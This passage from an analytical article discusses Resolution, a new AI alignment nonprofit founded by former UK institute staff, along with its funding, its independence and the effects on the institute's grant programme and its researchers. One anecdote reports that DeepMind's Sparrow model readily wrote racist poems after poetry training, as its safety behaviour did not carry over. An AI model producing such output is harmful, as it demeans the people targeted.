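They also expect different kinds of theory to fill each other's gaps. For example, learning theory might show when in training a model is easiest to influence, and debate and similar methods might show which behaviour to encourage then. If AI surpasses people in three years, separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will have six chances to combine their work, while colleagues in one building can do it every week.

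The other reasons are more practical. Developers are keeping some of their strongest models from the public for long periods, and may share them only with outsiders who have good security. Ten small organisations would each have to pay for that security, so forming one large organisation avoids paying for it ten times. The founders also expect to find it easier to raise money as one organisation.

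Resolution's reliance on AI to do research is its riskiest idea. The founders want models to write proofs and run experiments, with theory and experiment each used to check the other. They say they aren't confident this will work in time, because a model can make mistakes that only a researcher with very good judgement would notice.

They considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to making advanced AI safe, they can say so more loudly from outside. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, and that anyone who joins will feel pressure to work on the same ones.

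Irving told 80,000 Hours a story that helps to explain his doubts about the companies' approach. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow, which mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When the team also taught it to write poetry, its good behaviour didn't carry over to the new kind of task, and it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

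If the research goes well, Resolution could show a developer that one training method fails in certain conditions and that another works. As with research funded by the institute's grants, the developer can still choose not to act on the findings.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation in *Import AI 461* because it would have the independence to "raise the alarm" about dangerous work at the frontier companies. Irving has already told 80,000 Hours that the time to slow down is "now". A serving official whose colleagues need early access to the companies' models would probably have said so more cautiously.

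But Resolution also wants access to unreleased models. A company that disliked its conclusions could stop sharing those models, as it could with the institute, and Resolution has no government to complain on its behalf. It also depends on a single funder for now, and its research directors all report to Irving. The founders plan to give each director a lot of freedom over research and hiring, which should prevent some of the uniformity they dislike in the companies.

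### A loss for the state or a larger successor?

The British government has clearly lost expertise it paid for. Its team wrote a research agenda, judged hundreds of proposals and got to know researchers in dozens of fields, and several of the team's leading members now work for a nonprofit based in California. They had also been advising grantees, whose projects continue. A replacement can read the files but won't know, for instance, why a sponsor advised an economist to drop half of her original plan.

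One could also see Resolution as the programme's biggest success. Its founders say a main reason they joined forces was that they had worked together while some were at the institute and others at Timaeus. They introduce the alignment team as the people who ran a "£30m Alignment Project", so they evidently think the fund counts in their favour. With $160 million, they can pursue ideas about debate that the institute could only list as open problems.

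Both accounts could be wrong about how much the fund mattered. Irving had a strong reputation long before the fund existed, and he was moving to California anyway. He might have raised the same money even if the institute had never awarded a grant.

Coefficient Giving could help settle this by publishing its reasons for the grant. If its staff relied on how well Irving's team had run the Alignment Project, the programme deserves some of the credit. It would also help to know how the alignment team and Timaeus started working together, and whether the fund played a part.

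Resolution's hiring will provide more evidence. If a third of its researchers in 2028 first worked on alignment with a grant from the institute, the fund will have supplied people Resolution couldn't otherwise have found. If nearly all come from AI companies and established safety groups, Resolution will mostly have moved existing researchers from one employer to another. Its founders accept that they may worsen the shortage of experienced people for everyone else.

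Resolution also has a small budget for funding other groups, though its founders haven't said how big it is. It could use this money to support the institute's grantees or the 41 teams that lost in the final round. Funding all 41 at the average award would cost about £18 million ($25 million), or 15% of Resolution's grant.

The British side is easier to check. If the institute hires another strong alignment team and starts a new grant round in 2027, the state will have lost about a year and gained a capable partner. If it does neither, the state will have given up the programme while a private donor pays for its successor.

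So far the loss is clearer than the gain, because the people have left and Resolution hasn't had time to influence a developer. Resolution could still have more influence than the fund, since it has more money and its staff can concentrate on one set of problems. But ministers won't be able to choose those problems, or tell Resolution to carry on if its donors lose interest.

### Charity that depends on share prices

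Public grants may still be needed even though private money for AI safety is growing quickly, because much of the expected growth depends on the success of the companies that the researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and argues that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Anthropic filed to go public in October. Only some of the new money would go to AI safety, and Coefficient Giving says it's unclear how much will arrive or when.

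Resolution hopes to benefit from this money. When it announced its grant, it mentioned the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic share sale as possible sources of an "enormous influx" of donations to the field. If Resolution proved in 2028 that a training method every developer uses will fail in more capable models, and investors believed the proof, AI shares could fall sharply, along with the wealth of the people funding Resolution and similar groups. The researchers would be aware of this conflict even if nobody threatened them.

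Government grants don't have this weakness. A fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't directly reduce the institute's budget, and might even be a reason to increase it, although ministers can still lose interest or reorganise a department. A field with both kinds of funding would be safer than one that relied on either alone, which is a good reason for another public round even in a year when Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion.

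### Researchers who have already changed subject

Researchers who moved into AI safety on the fund's grants took a career risk. For example, a statistician might have won a two-year grant in spring 2026 and hired a young researcher to work with her on rare failures in AI models. She would need to apply for more money by the middle of 2027. If there were no second round, she could apply to an ordinary statistics funder, but its reviewers might wonder why she had spent two years on AI safety. Her new papers might also have had less impact than her old ones, as often happens when researchers change subjects.

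She has a permanent job and can return to her old research. Her younger colleague is in a harder position because he has a short contract, a few papers in a new field and no established reputation in the old one. Resolution is unlikely to hire him, because it doesn't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could leave younger researchers with fewer opportunities, and say they want ideas for creating some.

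Senior theorists have more places to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on the subject. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the Alignment Project's advisers, has co-founded RESI, a nonprofit that aims to define exactly what "safe" means for AI and design systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secret communication. These organisations could take over part of the fund's job of attracting theorists, but they are less obviously suited to psychologists or economists.

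One round of grants can still have a lasting effect, since someone like Dirk Bergemann can keep writing about the design of rules for AI agents without another grant. But if no more grants follow, the researchers who stay with the subject will mostly be those who can afford to continue without them, and the fund will have paid the rest to change subject only temporarily.

A break also affects the teams that the institute rejected at the first stage and invited to reapply. Some may have spent months improving their proposals. If the British government publishes another list of problems for mathematicians to work on, these teams may be the least willing to respond.

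The institute could limit the damage fairly cheaply. Extending 20 of the best projects at £200,000 each would cost £4 million, about 3% of the extra money it received in October. It could also announce now whether and when it will run another grant round, so that universities know whether to keep staff on. The two-year grants last until about early 2028, which leaves time to plan for those teams, but any team that started a six-month project in the spring has already had to decide what to do next.
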